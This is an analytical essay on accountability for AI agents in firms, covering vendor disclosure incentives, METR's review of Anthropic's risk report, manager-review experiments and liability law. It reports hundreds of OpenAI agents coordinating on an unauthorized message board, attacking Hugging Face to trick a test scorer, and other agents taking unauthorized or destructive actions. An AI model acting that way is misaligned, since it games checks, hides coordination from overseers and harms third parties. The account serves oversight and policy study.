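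A company that directs its own agent has a better reason to look for misaligned behavior, because it bears most of the loss. It has less reason to report what it finds, because disclosure would embarrass the company while much of the benefit would go to other users of the same model. A company that can blame a supplier may be more forthcoming. Crane's public account of the PocketOS deletion was unusually detailed, perhaps partly because he placed much of the blame on Railway. Outside testers have no sales of the model to protect. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's tests.

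Fear of losing sales doesn't always stop a company from disclosing incidents, since Anthropic disclosed its first three itself. The company says it relied on a fast automated search because it wanted to report soon, and that search missed the fourth incident.

Reputation is supposed to give contractors a lasting reason to be honest and careful, but when a vendor replaces a model, the existing record is of an agent that no longer does the work. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks will probably appear at least once in 30,000. At 10 million tasks a month, the vendor processes that many in just over two hours. The manufacturer needs 15 months, and the vendor may well update the model again before then. Customers can therefore gather little evidence of their own about any one version, and they depend on what the vendor tells them.

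The vendor's record is still evidence of how it trains and tests its models. For example, Anthropic had already described its motivated reasoning problem in earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses the same kind of inference in the company's favor, arguing in part that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. It also lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A vendor's reputation is therefore more useful for judging a small update than a much more capable model.

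Even a lasting reputation helps only if buyers can recognize bad work. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which some machines copy themselves too fast and nobody can perfectly distinguish them from good ones. The faulty machines take over, and human consumption falls to zero. A pump maker's support agents don't copy themselves, so it faces nothing this extreme, but the model shows that competition can't be relied on to remove a fault that buyers can't see.

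### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic develops, employs and oversees Claude, so it doesn't have to persuade a vendor to share records or a customer to supply context. Its August 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blog's commentary on the report, notes that the previous rating was "very low".

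The report distinguishes misalignment that runs through all of a model's behavior from misalignment that appears only in certain circumstances, as with the one-in-10,000 support agent. Anthropic acknowledges that cases of the second kind may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. Anthropic also asked Claude to review the risk assessment, which is an argument about how far such models can be trusted, and the report includes that review.

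In October, METR's best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

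That agreement is uncomfortable because reassurance based on what models can't do stops being valid as they improve. The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, although it did neither.

METR had reached a similar verdict on another part of Anthropic's previous risk report. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude automating research was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", a small mistake that the company's own staff had missed. According to the cybersecurity blog, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had taken eleven months to notice a larger mistake, a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters meant to catch dangerous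 requests. That gap concerned chemical and biological weapons, not misalignment.

Developing, employing and overseeing the same AI agents doesn't make a company more willing to show outsiders its evidence. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep that evidence from other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

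Better access would not solve everything either. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to know whether training made it safer or only better at the test.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI likewise developed, employed and oversaw the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the victim was another company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers mainly July 7 to 13. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. On July 8, one agent concluded that its task had no legitimate solution and started an unauthorized message board. Within hours, more than 50 agents were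 posting there. Eventually about 1,200 used it to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

One of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026) of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, summarized the findings. Agents most often wrote that they joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. They seldom seemed to want to deceive people. Hundreds of agents wrote down similar plans, so an honest error is implausible, and no outsider had taken control of them. The behavior was misaligned in the ordinary sense that the agents pursued a passing score instead of the test's purpose.

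Hugging Face and OpenAI separately noticed signs of trouble, but the behavior had begun much earlier. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI later said in a conference presentation that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, about two months before the attack. An overseer that had acted on the first boards might have prevented the attack on another company. The compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13.

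The incident also breaks the support example's assumption that tasks go wrong independently, because one agent's message changed what hundreds of others did. A monitor that judges each transcript separately could pick up many minor oddities and miss the joint effort, so it also needs to count alarms over time. The vendor in the example gets about 15 alarms an hour, so a sudden run of 50 about the same thing would stand out even though most single alarms are false. However, about 500 of the agents on the message board did not join the attack.

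Two METR staff members and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning. They did not have time to read them all, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models for the analysis, although one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol, had accounted for about 5 percent of the activity. In one case, the analyzing model failed to make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no evidence that the omission was deliberate, but a blind spot shared by the model and the agent would produce the same result.

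The investigators also couldn't repeat the agents' tasks with one thing changed at a time, because OpenAI had deactivated the internal model behind most of the activity and restricted access to it. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the most useful experiments. The agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards from the investigation, so METR did not examine whether better monitoring would have caught the message boards in May.

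## How managers review the work of an "AI employee"

Many controls on an AI agent end with a person approving its work. The pump manufacturer's invoice agent might prepare payments for a supervisor to release, much as a manager at BNY has to approve the code fixes that the bank's agents write. If the supervisor releases everything unread, the approval step delays payments and gives the company little protection. How carefully people check may depend partly on whether their company calls the agent a tool or an employee, even though the label doesn't change the software.

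Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested this on managers in human resources (HR) and finance. They use "AI employee" to mean an agent with a formal role in the organization, such as a defined set of tasks, access to data or some authority to act. In their example, which is almost the same as the invoice agent, a company names its agent Heath Ledger, lists it on the finance team's chart and gives it monthly performance reviews. A human manager must approve any payment before it goes out. The same software could do all of this without the name or the place on the chart.

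In a survey of 1,261 managers, 23 percent worked at companies that list AI agents on an org chart, and 31 percent said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate. Companies that list agents tend to be large. Their managers also seem to think of themselves as careful, since 66 percent said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59 percent elsewhere. The managers came from a professional expert network and worked in only two fields, so these percentages don't describe companies in general.

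### The same drafts under three labels

The experiment took place about a week after the survey, in January 2026 according to its public registration (Bedard et al., 2026, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*). Of the managers who came back, 813 passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. HR managers got job descriptions, and finance managers got budget documents.

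Managers in the same field all reviewed identical drafts, but the researchers randomly varied what they were told about who wrote them. Some managers read that they had produced the drafts themselves with an AI tool. Others read that the author was an employee who reported to them, either an AI named ALEX-3 or a human named Alex.

Wiles and colleagues scored each review with a measure called F1, which combines the share of planted errors a manager caught (recall) with the share of the manager's flags that were real errors (precision):

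F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, a manager who raises 12 flags, 8 of them correct, on documents with 20 errors has a recall of 0.40, a precision of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.50, which is close to the average in the experiment. Managers who thought they were checking a tool's work caught only about 41 percent of the errors, so human review missed most errors even when the work wasn't labeled as an AI employee's.

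After the review, managers could ask for a second reviewer. When this was free, nearly all did. The researchers then attached a bet to the request. Managers who asked for a second reviewer gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Finally, each manager divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the company's leaders and the AI system.

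Across all 813 managers, the AI-employee label had no significant effect on accuracy or on requests for review. The results were different for managers whose companies already listed agents on an organizational chart. The table gives estimates for that subgroup, calculated by adding each label's estimated effect to the average for the tool label.

| Managers at companies that list agents | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
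|---|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (F1) | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Share of errors caught | 37% | 30% | 42% |
| Asked for a second reviewer despite the bet | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% | 57% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% | 0% |

The drop in checking didn't appear when the employee was human, so the word "employee" isn't enough to explain it. It would have been if managers checked any subordinate's work less closely than a draft they made themselves. If anything, managers in the human-employee group checked more carefully and asked for less help. Managers across the groups seem to have treated an AI employee differently from both a tool and a person.

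The last column is the least certain. Wiles and colleagues describe the human label's effect on requests for review as close to zero, although their estimate for this subgroup is a 14-point drop. Their formal comparison of the AI employee with the human one adds less evidence than it appears to. It repeats the main test's regression with a different reference group, so its estimate of how much the subgroup differs is identical.

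### Whether a second reviewer makes up for it

Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the extra requests amount to passing the buck (Rogelberg, 2026, *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*). A newer version of the paper calls this a "hot potato" effect, according to a newsletter post by Heil (2026), also titled *Putting AI on the Org Chart*.

A kinder interpretation is that asking for a second reviewer was probably the right choice for most managers in the subgroup, since the average one caught well under half the errors. The draft measures whether managers asked when they had checked badly and declined when they had checked well. Among managers at companies that list agents, the AI-employee label improved this match by about 17 percentage points. They may not have become better judges of their own work, though, because almost anything that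 made them ask more often would have improved the match.

The experiment stopped before any second review took place, so the quality of the final documents is unknown. As a rough estimate, if a second reviewer catches 37 percent of the remaining errors, and managers' requests for a second review are unrelated to how many errors they missed, about 51 of every 100 original errors would remain under either label. With the tool label, managers leave 63 errors and send half the documents for a second review, while with the AI-employee label they leave 70 and send 72 percent.

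On these assumptions the label doesn't lower the final quality, but it raises the number of second reviews the company pays for from 50 to 72. If the second reviewer also thinks of the drafts as an AI employee's work and catches only 30 percent of what is left, about 55 errors remain. A small company may have no second reviewer. In the pump manufacturer's accounts office, the supervisor's check is probably the last one before the bank.

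### The right to approve and effective control

Wiles and colleagues explain the drop in checking with a distinction from a 1997 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision, which comes from initiative and information. A supervisor who releases payments has formal authority over them. But if only the agent has compared the invoices with the delivery records, and the supervisor accepts whatever it recommends, the agent has real authority.

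Giving up effective control over human subordinates can be worthwhile. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, subordinates who expect the boss to accept their proposals have more reason to work hard at finding good ones. An AI agent doesn't work harder when its supervisor stops checking, so the company loses the check without gaining the extra effort.

The "AI employee" label could shift control to the agent, either because managers trust it more or because they feel less responsible for its mistakes. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles suggests that managers assume their company wouldn't have assigned them a bad AI employee, but thinks the feeling that "it's already not my job" matters more. The experiment gives some support to this view, because the label didn't make managers more confident about signing off on the documents, as greater trust in ALEX-3 should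 have.

A fairly small drop in how responsible a supervisor feels could stop them from checking. Suppose checking a batch of payments takes effort worth $20 to the supervisor and prevents $40 of losses on average. A supervisor who feels 51 percent responsible counts $20.40 of those losses as their own and does the check. One who feels 42 percent responsible counts only $16.80 and skips it, even though the company would still gain from the check. *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a theoretical paper, finds similar thresholds for differences in skill. In its model, workers who differ only slightly in how well they can verify AI output may behave very differently, and some rationally check too little, even without any bias.

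Shifting responsibility to the AI system also doesn't help a company hold anyone accountable for mistakes. A company can retrain, discipline or reassign a human employee. One manager told the researchers that nobody was going to withhold a bonus from the AI, and that when it made a mistake, "it's on the technology".

### How much weight the subgroup can bear

Managers in the subgroup saw a randomly assigned label, so the difference between labels there is an experimental result. But companies weren't randomly assigned to list agents, so either the listing or something else about those companies may make managers sensitive to the label. Wiles and colleagues checked managers' use of AI, the technology industry and company size, and none reproduced the pattern. They don't report the same check for rank, although 43 percent of respondents at companies that list agents held the lowest of the survey's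 three ranks, compared with 30 percent elsewhere. Junior managers may be more willing to hand a decision to someone else, whether or not their company's chart lists agents.

The subgroup is also small, with only about 55 managers per label if it made up 23 percent of those who submitted reviews. The label's effect on accuracy differed by an estimated 8.4 points between these companies and others, with a 95 percent interval from about 1 to 16. The evidence is strongest for requests for a second reviewer and weakest for the shift in responsibility, which would not be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

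Researchers who look at enough subgroups will eventually find an effect in one of them, so it matters whether Bedard et al. chose this one in advance. The public part of their registration lists the outcomes but doesn't mention organizational charts, and the full analysis plan isn't public. Heil writes that the split was not the primary one the researchers had registered. They defend it with the reasonable argument that "AI employee" is only a phrase to managers who have never worked with one.

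The three stories differed in more than the label. Finance managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Six months without a reported disaster is a reason to check an agent's work a little less, whatever the agent is called. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because managers weren't as lenient with the human Alex, who had also been there for six months, though the story described Alex as a recent hire. Some managers also didn't take in who had drafted the documents. About 76 percent of the tool group could say afterwards, compared with 89 percent of the AI-employee group.

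The account above comes from a preliminary draft of March 2026, and later summaries differ from it. The draft describes the fall in F1 as 16 percent lower error detection. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, reports 18 percent fewer errors caught, and Heil gives 17 percent from the newer version. These differences hardly matter, but BCG's summary of the article by Kropp and colleagues has a more important omission. It gives the figure for "more than 1,200 managers" without mentioning that it comes from a subgroup. Rogelberg also reports that the AI-employee label made participants more worried about their jobs, but the experiment in the draft found no such effect. The draft's survey found only that this worry was correlated with how leaders talk about AI.

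The experiment is decent evidence that the "AI employee" label can make managers in some companies check an agent's work less thoroughly, but it gives little basis for estimating how many companies are affected or how large the effect is.

### Managing an agent without calling it an employee

*Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026), published in Harvard Business Review the same year, seems to give the opposite advice. It recommends treating agents "less like new technology and more like employees". Companies should introduce agents gradually and give each one a written job description, clear boundaries, regular evaluation and a human supervisor. An article from the American Association for Physician Leadership gives similar advice. It argues that an agent needs a defined scope of authority because it might take a wrong action, not just write something wrong as a chatbot that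 drafts emails might.

Wiles and colleagues give surprisingly similar practical advice. They recommend an explicitly accountable human owner for each agent, minimum standards of review for high-stakes decisions, and second reviews that add to careful checking without replacing it. Kropp told Rogelberg that the researchers don't oppose putting AI on the org chart or giving it a name, as long as companies manage the change in behavior that follows.

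The two sides disagree mostly about the label, and the experiment tested only the label's effect. Every manager had the same documents, time and tools for flagging errors. No group had a job description for the agent or a record of its past mistakes, so the results aren't evidence against Fuller's management practices. Those practices might offset the label's effect, because a supervisor who sees a monthly count of the agent's errors has a reason to keep looking for them.

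Fuller also expects this approach to help people accept agents, partly by assigning agents tasks that frustrate staff. The AI-employee label alone didn't make managers more eager to adopt AI, but about 90 percent were already eager, which left little room for an increase. The experiment also didn't involve choosing tasks.

A company can adopt these practices without calling the agent an employee. Besides limiting and testing its invoice agent, the pump manufacturer could list it on the chart as "invoice matching software", under the name of the accounts supervisor who answers for it. The approval screen could display "You are releasing 14 payments" instead of a message that a colleague named Ivy has finished them. The payment software could also block any payment over $5,000 until the supervisor has opened the delivery record. That last measure doesn't depend on how responsible the supervisor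 feels, although the supervisor could still open the record without reading it.

### Other evidence about reviewers

There seems to be no published replication yet, and related studies don't all agree. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments led by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report without judging the quality of the work. They trusted 68 percent of employees who hadn't used AI and only 24 percent of those who had. Mentioning AI made these supervisors more suspicious, whereas calling it an employee made some of Wiles's managers less careful.

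The two results are compatible because Meyers's supervisors were judging a person who had used AI and could still be blamed. A supervisor who distrusts a report also won't necessarily check it more closely, and may instead send it back or just think less of its author.

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), a set of field experiments on teams of people and AI, notes that delegating to an AI is socially easier than delegating to a person, since there is no relationship to protect. This should make checking easier, because managers can return work repeatedly without worrying about offending the AI. But a manager with no relationship to protect may also see less point in giving feedback. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, the human label raised managers' willingness to coach the author of the drafts by about 8 percentage points compared with the tool label, while the AI-employee label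 had no significant effect.

A field trial may show whether personal ownership changes this. In *Creating AI Coworkers*, Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026) registered a study at a large consulting firm whose employees can train AI agents on their own knowledge. Half of the employees receive credit for the agents they create, through recognition and promotion opportunities. The trial is about credit, not blame, but employees who are credited with an agent may also take more interest in its mistakes.

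None of these studies tests how people review work from a contracted agent. Wiles's managers saw drafts from a tool or a subordinate, not an outside supplier, so the experiment can't show whether people check an agent's work better or worse when they buy it than when they run the agent in-house. They might check it better because a client that can refuse to pay for bad work has a reason to look for errors before accepting it. But a client might also assume that errors are the vendor's problem, and the contract may make that partly true for a vendor, unlike for ALEX-3. To test this, a fourth group of managers could review the same drafts, presented as the work of an outside firm's agent, with half of the group told that the firm gives refunds for errors reported within 30 days.

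## Who answers when an agent causes harm

A client can leave an agent's errors to the vendor only if the law or a contract makes the vendor pay for them. Suppose the pump manufacturer's support agent wrongly tells a customer that a pump can handle a certain acid. The pump leaks and burns a maintenance worker. The worker has no contract with the manufacturer or its vendor and can't sue the software, so someone else has to pay. If human support staff had made the error, who pays would depend a good deal on whether the manufacturer employed them or hired an outside firm.

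### Employees, contractors and the right to control

If the manufacturer's delivery driver hits a cyclist on the way to a customer, the manufacturer has to compensate the cyclist, even if it chose, trained and supervised the driver carefully. This rule, called vicarious liability, covers what employees do within their work, so it wouldn't normally cover a driver who borrowed the van for the weekend. If an independent courier has the same accident, the courier usually pays and the manufacturer doesn't.

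The main test for telling an employee from a contractor, which Coase took from a legal textbook, is the right to control how the work is done. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that courts consider both the contract and the control the client exercises. Calling a driver a contractor may therefore not protect a manufacturer from liability if it sets the driver's route, hours and speed.

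Control matters because it usually comes with the power to prevent accidents. The manufacturer can give its own driver a less rushed schedule, but it can't do that for the courier's drivers. In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis writes that companies answer for their employees because they control and benefit from what employees do, and because they are in the best position to correct them. Holding companies responsible also helps victims, since a company can usually pay more than its driver.

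The rule for contractors has exceptions. A client is liable for its own carelessness if it picks a courier it should have known was unsafe. The law also imposes some duties that a client can't delegate, such as a shop's duty to keep its premises reasonably safe for customers. And a client may be liable for harm from unusually dangerous work, such as blasting, even if it chose a competent contractor.

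### Applying the rule to software

An AI agent isn't a legal person and owes nobody a duty of care, so strictly speaking it can't commit a wrong for which its deployer would be vicariously liable. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) adds that vicarious liability depends on an employer's right to control an employee's actions, which a company may lack when an agent acts autonomously and unforeseeably. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives the example of a founder who staffs a startup with AI agents instead of people. The agents could do things that would be crimes or civil wrongs if a person did them, yet it might be hard to hold the founder vicariously liable.

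The burned worker would still have other claims. Gabison and Xian explain that anyone harmed by a defective product can sue any company in its supply chain, usually without having to prove carelessness. For a service, the victim normally has to show that the provider didn't take reasonable care. Software has features of both products and services, and they think agents become more like services as they become more autonomous. A client can also be liable for choosing or supervising an agent carelessly. If the manufacturer's agent hands work to a second agent, Gabison and Xian expect courts to treat a bad choice of second agent as a failure of supervision.

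In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt warns against copying the control test unchanged. If less control meant less liability, a company could protect itself in court by removing its approval steps. Kolt would instead ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. For the pump, this might mean asking which company had seen the agent's safety tests and which could have stopped it from answering questions about acids.

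Kolt finds agency law more useful for deciding when someone should be liable. Under the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, principals are liable for wrongful acts they authorized and for harm caused by their own negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents, but doubts that it should cover only foreseeable harm, because these agents are so unpredictable. Another difficulty is that the law expects more care from specialists. If that standard applied to specialist AI agents, companies like OpenAI and Google might avoid making them and leave the field to companies with less money and less reliable products.

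Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, want to use agency law only as an analogy. Under agency law, when a human agent's instructions are incomplete, the agent's authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed the principal wanted. In their example, an assistant who has to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning probably has the authority to pay $150 for FedEx, even though the postal service would have cost $75. For AI agents, Desai and Riedl rely more on technical limits, such as requiring an agent to authenticate itself before it can use another company's service. They fear that treating software as a legal agent would lead to legal personhood for software and give companies a shield against liability.

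In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), Diamantis proposes that an algorithm count as employed by a corporation that substantially controls it and substantially benefits from it. The corporation would then be liable for harm the algorithm caused, as if a human employee had caused it, and victims could use rules that courts already know. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), however, he sets out criteria for a good version of such liability and concludes that most available versions fail them.

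Under Diamantis's definition, the manufacturer would clearly employ an invoice agent that it ran on its own computers. If it used an outcome service instead, it would get the benefit but have little control, so the vendor would more likely be the employer. A rented model is harder to classify because the manufacturer directs the work while the vendor controls the training and earns money from every token, so both might count as employers. Kolt's objection also applies to this definition, since a company could try to keep its control just below "substantial".

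Desai and Riedl, like Diamantis, want companies to pay, and they disagree with him mostly about the legal route. The route still matters for a deployer that buys results. Under Diamantis's test, the deployer might escape liability because it lacked control, whereas a claim for careless selection would depend on what it checked before buying the service.

One option Hadfield and Koh describe for making sure someone is accountable is to register every agent that enters into transactions to a person or company, which would be responsible for everything the agent does. This would go further than most existing law, which seldom makes people pay for harm they couldn't foresee or avoid. A principal is also normally liable only for acts within an agent's actual or apparent authority, and it is hard to say what an instruction as general as "go make $1 million" authorizes.

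The other way is legal personhood, which would require agents to have their own assets. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a version called the A-corp, a legal entity for AI agents that would have human owners. The owners could lose what they had invested, and courts could sometimes make them pay more under existing company law. The paper argues that limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps, which would make agents easier to identify. It allows for unlimited liability if experience shows that owners need to bear more of the cost. While liability is limited, an A-corp with little money would be a poor source of compensation for the burned worker.

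### Air Canada, Workday and OpenAI

Courts and tribunals have already decided some of these questions. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that a discount was available, but the airline later refused to give it. When the customer brought a claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.

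The tribunal in *Moffatt* treated the chatbot's statements as part of the airline's own website, so it didn't have to decide whether the chatbot was like an employee. The pump manufacturer would probably be in the same position if it put a vendor's support agent on its site. Desai and Riedl note that OpenAI's published rules for its models rank the deploying company's instructions above the user's. They write that, in legal terms, such an agent would represent the company and not the customer. *Moffatt* is a small-claims decision and doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that blaming the software is a weak defense.

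In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing the vendor of AI screening tools that many employers use, alleging that the tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday argued that the employment statutes didn't cover it because it wasn't the applicants' employer. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the applicants' theory that Workday was an employment agency. But it accepted that Workday itself, rather than its software, could be its customers' agent, because the customers had plausibly delegated to Workday the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains that this brings Workday within the statutes' definition of an employer.

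In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action. *Operational Agency* (2026) reports that the court also ordered a list of the employers that had used certain AI features, and that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission filed a brief arguing that AI vendors can be liable as agents. In June 2026 the court ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The law firm Duane Morris notes that this ruling, on Workday's motion to dismiss, was not a final decision on the merits.

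If the applicants' theory succeeds, vendors will face more legal risk when they make decisions for their customers. Some may respond by selling tools that only make recommendations and leave the final decision to the customer. A customer that approves every recommendation without reading it would again be responsible for decisions over which it has little control.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI made, ran and directed its own agents, so there is no separate vendor to blame, and the dispute may depend largely on what the company should have foreseen. Its agents' use of unauthorized message boards in the months before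 the attack could be important evidence. The case is at an early stage, and the allegations are unproven.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act tries to prevent harm by imposing duties in advance. It distinguishes between the provider of an AI system, which develops it and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

The act requires providers of systems it classifies as high-risk to manage risks, keep technical documentation, and design the systems so that they log events and people can oversee them. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system, and keep its logs. These duties have been postponed to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

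Since August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose models have had duties that include documenting the model and giving information to companies that build on it. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For now, the developer of a rented model has more enforceable duties under the act than the manufacturer that uses it to process invoices.

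Once the high-risk rules apply, they will give companies a reason to buy agents rather than build them. A manufacturer that buys a hiring agent will usually be only its deployer. If it builds one for its own use on a rented model, it will also be the provider and will have to do the testing and paperwork that a vendor could spread over many customers. A company that buys a high-risk system and substantially modifies it can also become its provider.

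The AI Act doesn't give victims compensation. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes AI providers strictly liable for defects, because it treats software as a product and providers as manufacturers. The directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It would help a worker injured by a defective agent's advice. It doesn't cover a company's financial losses, so it wouldn't help a foundry that lost money because an invoice agent failed to pay it.

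### A supplier too poor to pay

Liability makes companies careful only if they have enough to lose. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. A precaution that costs $60,000 a year, such as having an engineer check every answer about hazardous liquids, would cut the chance to 0.2 percent. The precaution is worth taking because it reduces the expected harm by $80,000 a year.

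What the precaution is worth to a particular company depends on how much that company would have to pay:

yearly saving = (0.01 − 0.002) × amount the company would pay

A deployer that would pay the full $10 million saves $80,000 and takes the precaution. A vendor with $2 million in assets can't lose more than that, so it saves only $16,000 and doesn't. The vendor would need at least $7.5 million at stake before the precaution paid for itself. (This assumes that the company pays whether or not it was careless. If careful companies owed nothing, the vendor would save $20,000, which is still too little.)

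The usual rule for contractors, which makes only the vendor liable, makes this worse. The victims bear $8 million of the loss, and nobody with enough money has a reason to pay for the precaution. If the deployer has to pay whatever the vendor can't, the precaution saves the deployer $64,000 a year and the vendor $16,000. The deployer could then pay the vendor between $44,000 and $64,000 extra to take the precaution, and both would be better off.

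| Who pays for the harm | Deployer's yearly saving | Vendor's yearly saving | Is the $60,000 precaution taken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer pays all $10 million | $80,000 | $0 | Yes, if the deployer can take it or pay the vendor to |
| Vendor pays up to $2 million; victims bear the rest | $0 | $16,000 | No |
| Vendor pays $2 million; deployer pays the rest | $64,000 | $16,000 | Yes, if the deployer pays the vendor enough and can check |
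| Insurer pays all $10 million and charges the vendor according to risk | $0 | $80,000 in premiums | Yes |

The deployer also has to know that the vendor is taking the precaution. The gain from it is only $20,000 a year, so if checking costs more than that, buying the work on these terms no longer makes sense. The deployer may then do better to run the agent itself and employ the engineer.

Companies often try to shift the loss by contract with an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. An indemnity from this vendor for the full $10 million is worth at most $2 million. It also doesn't stop the burned worker from suing the manufacturer, which would then have to recover what it can from the vendor.

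A liability cap can leave a rich vendor with as little reason to take precautions as a poor one. Suppose a vendor's contract limits what a customer can recover to a year's fees, or $50,000. If the vendor has no other liability, the precaution saves it only $400 a year for that customer. The cap doesn't bind people who never signed the contract, so the vendor has more reason to prevent injuries to them, provided they can sue it directly.

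Gabison and Xian argue that contracts are the best way to divide these risks, because providers can't anticipate every use of their agents. But legislators and courts first have to make clear who is liable when the contract doesn't settle it, so that both sides know what they are negotiating over. A small manufacturer that has to accept a vendor's standard terms may not be able to negotiate at all.

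Insurance can work better than an indemnity because the insurer has the money to pay for the harm. A premium that just covered the expected loss would be $100,000 a year without the precaution and $20,000 with it. The vendor would then spend $60,000 on the precaution to save $80,000. But it wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily, because being uninsured costs it only $20,000 a year on average. A customer or the law would have to require it. The insurer would also need to check whether the engineer was reviewing the answers, since a flat premium would remove the vendor's reason to pay for the review.

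Insurers face another problem because copies of one AI agent can fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 5,000 customers of the same vendor, each with a 1 percent annual chance of a $10 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 50 claims a year, or $500 million. If they all come from one bad update, it will pay nothing in most years and $50 billion about once a century. The average is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. Insurers would probably limit their coverage for any one model, which would leave the largest failures uninsured.

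The deployer may also have too few assets for liability to deter it. A manufacturer with $5 million would not take the precaution even if it were fully liable. Bringing an agent in-house therefore makes it safer in this respect only if the deployer has more to lose than the vendor. That would be true of BNY but might not be true of a startup like PocketOS. An A-corp with $2 million would have the same weak incentive as the vendor unless the law required it to carry insurance.

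### Buying the work and keeping the responsibility

Liability also affects which work a company buys from suppliers. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue in *Redrawing the AI Map* that AI agents will lead companies to buy more of some kinds of work, because agents make it cheaper to combine services from different suppliers. They don't expect this for all work, because moving a task to a supplier doesn't always move the responsibility for it.

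Their theory depends on the cost of verifying a result, in which they include the cost of showing that it is defensible as well as correct. It also depends on how far responsibility for the result can be transferred, for example through a warranty, certification or insurance. If a result is cheap to verify and responsibility for it can be transferred, they expect companies to buy the work as a component. If either condition fails, they expect the evidence, review and final approval to stay with whoever has to defend the result. When a job includes both kinds of work, they expect companies to split it.

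| Work | Verification cost | Can responsibility move? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data from invoices | Low | Yes | Buy |
| Signing off an audit | High | No | Keep with the accountable auditor |
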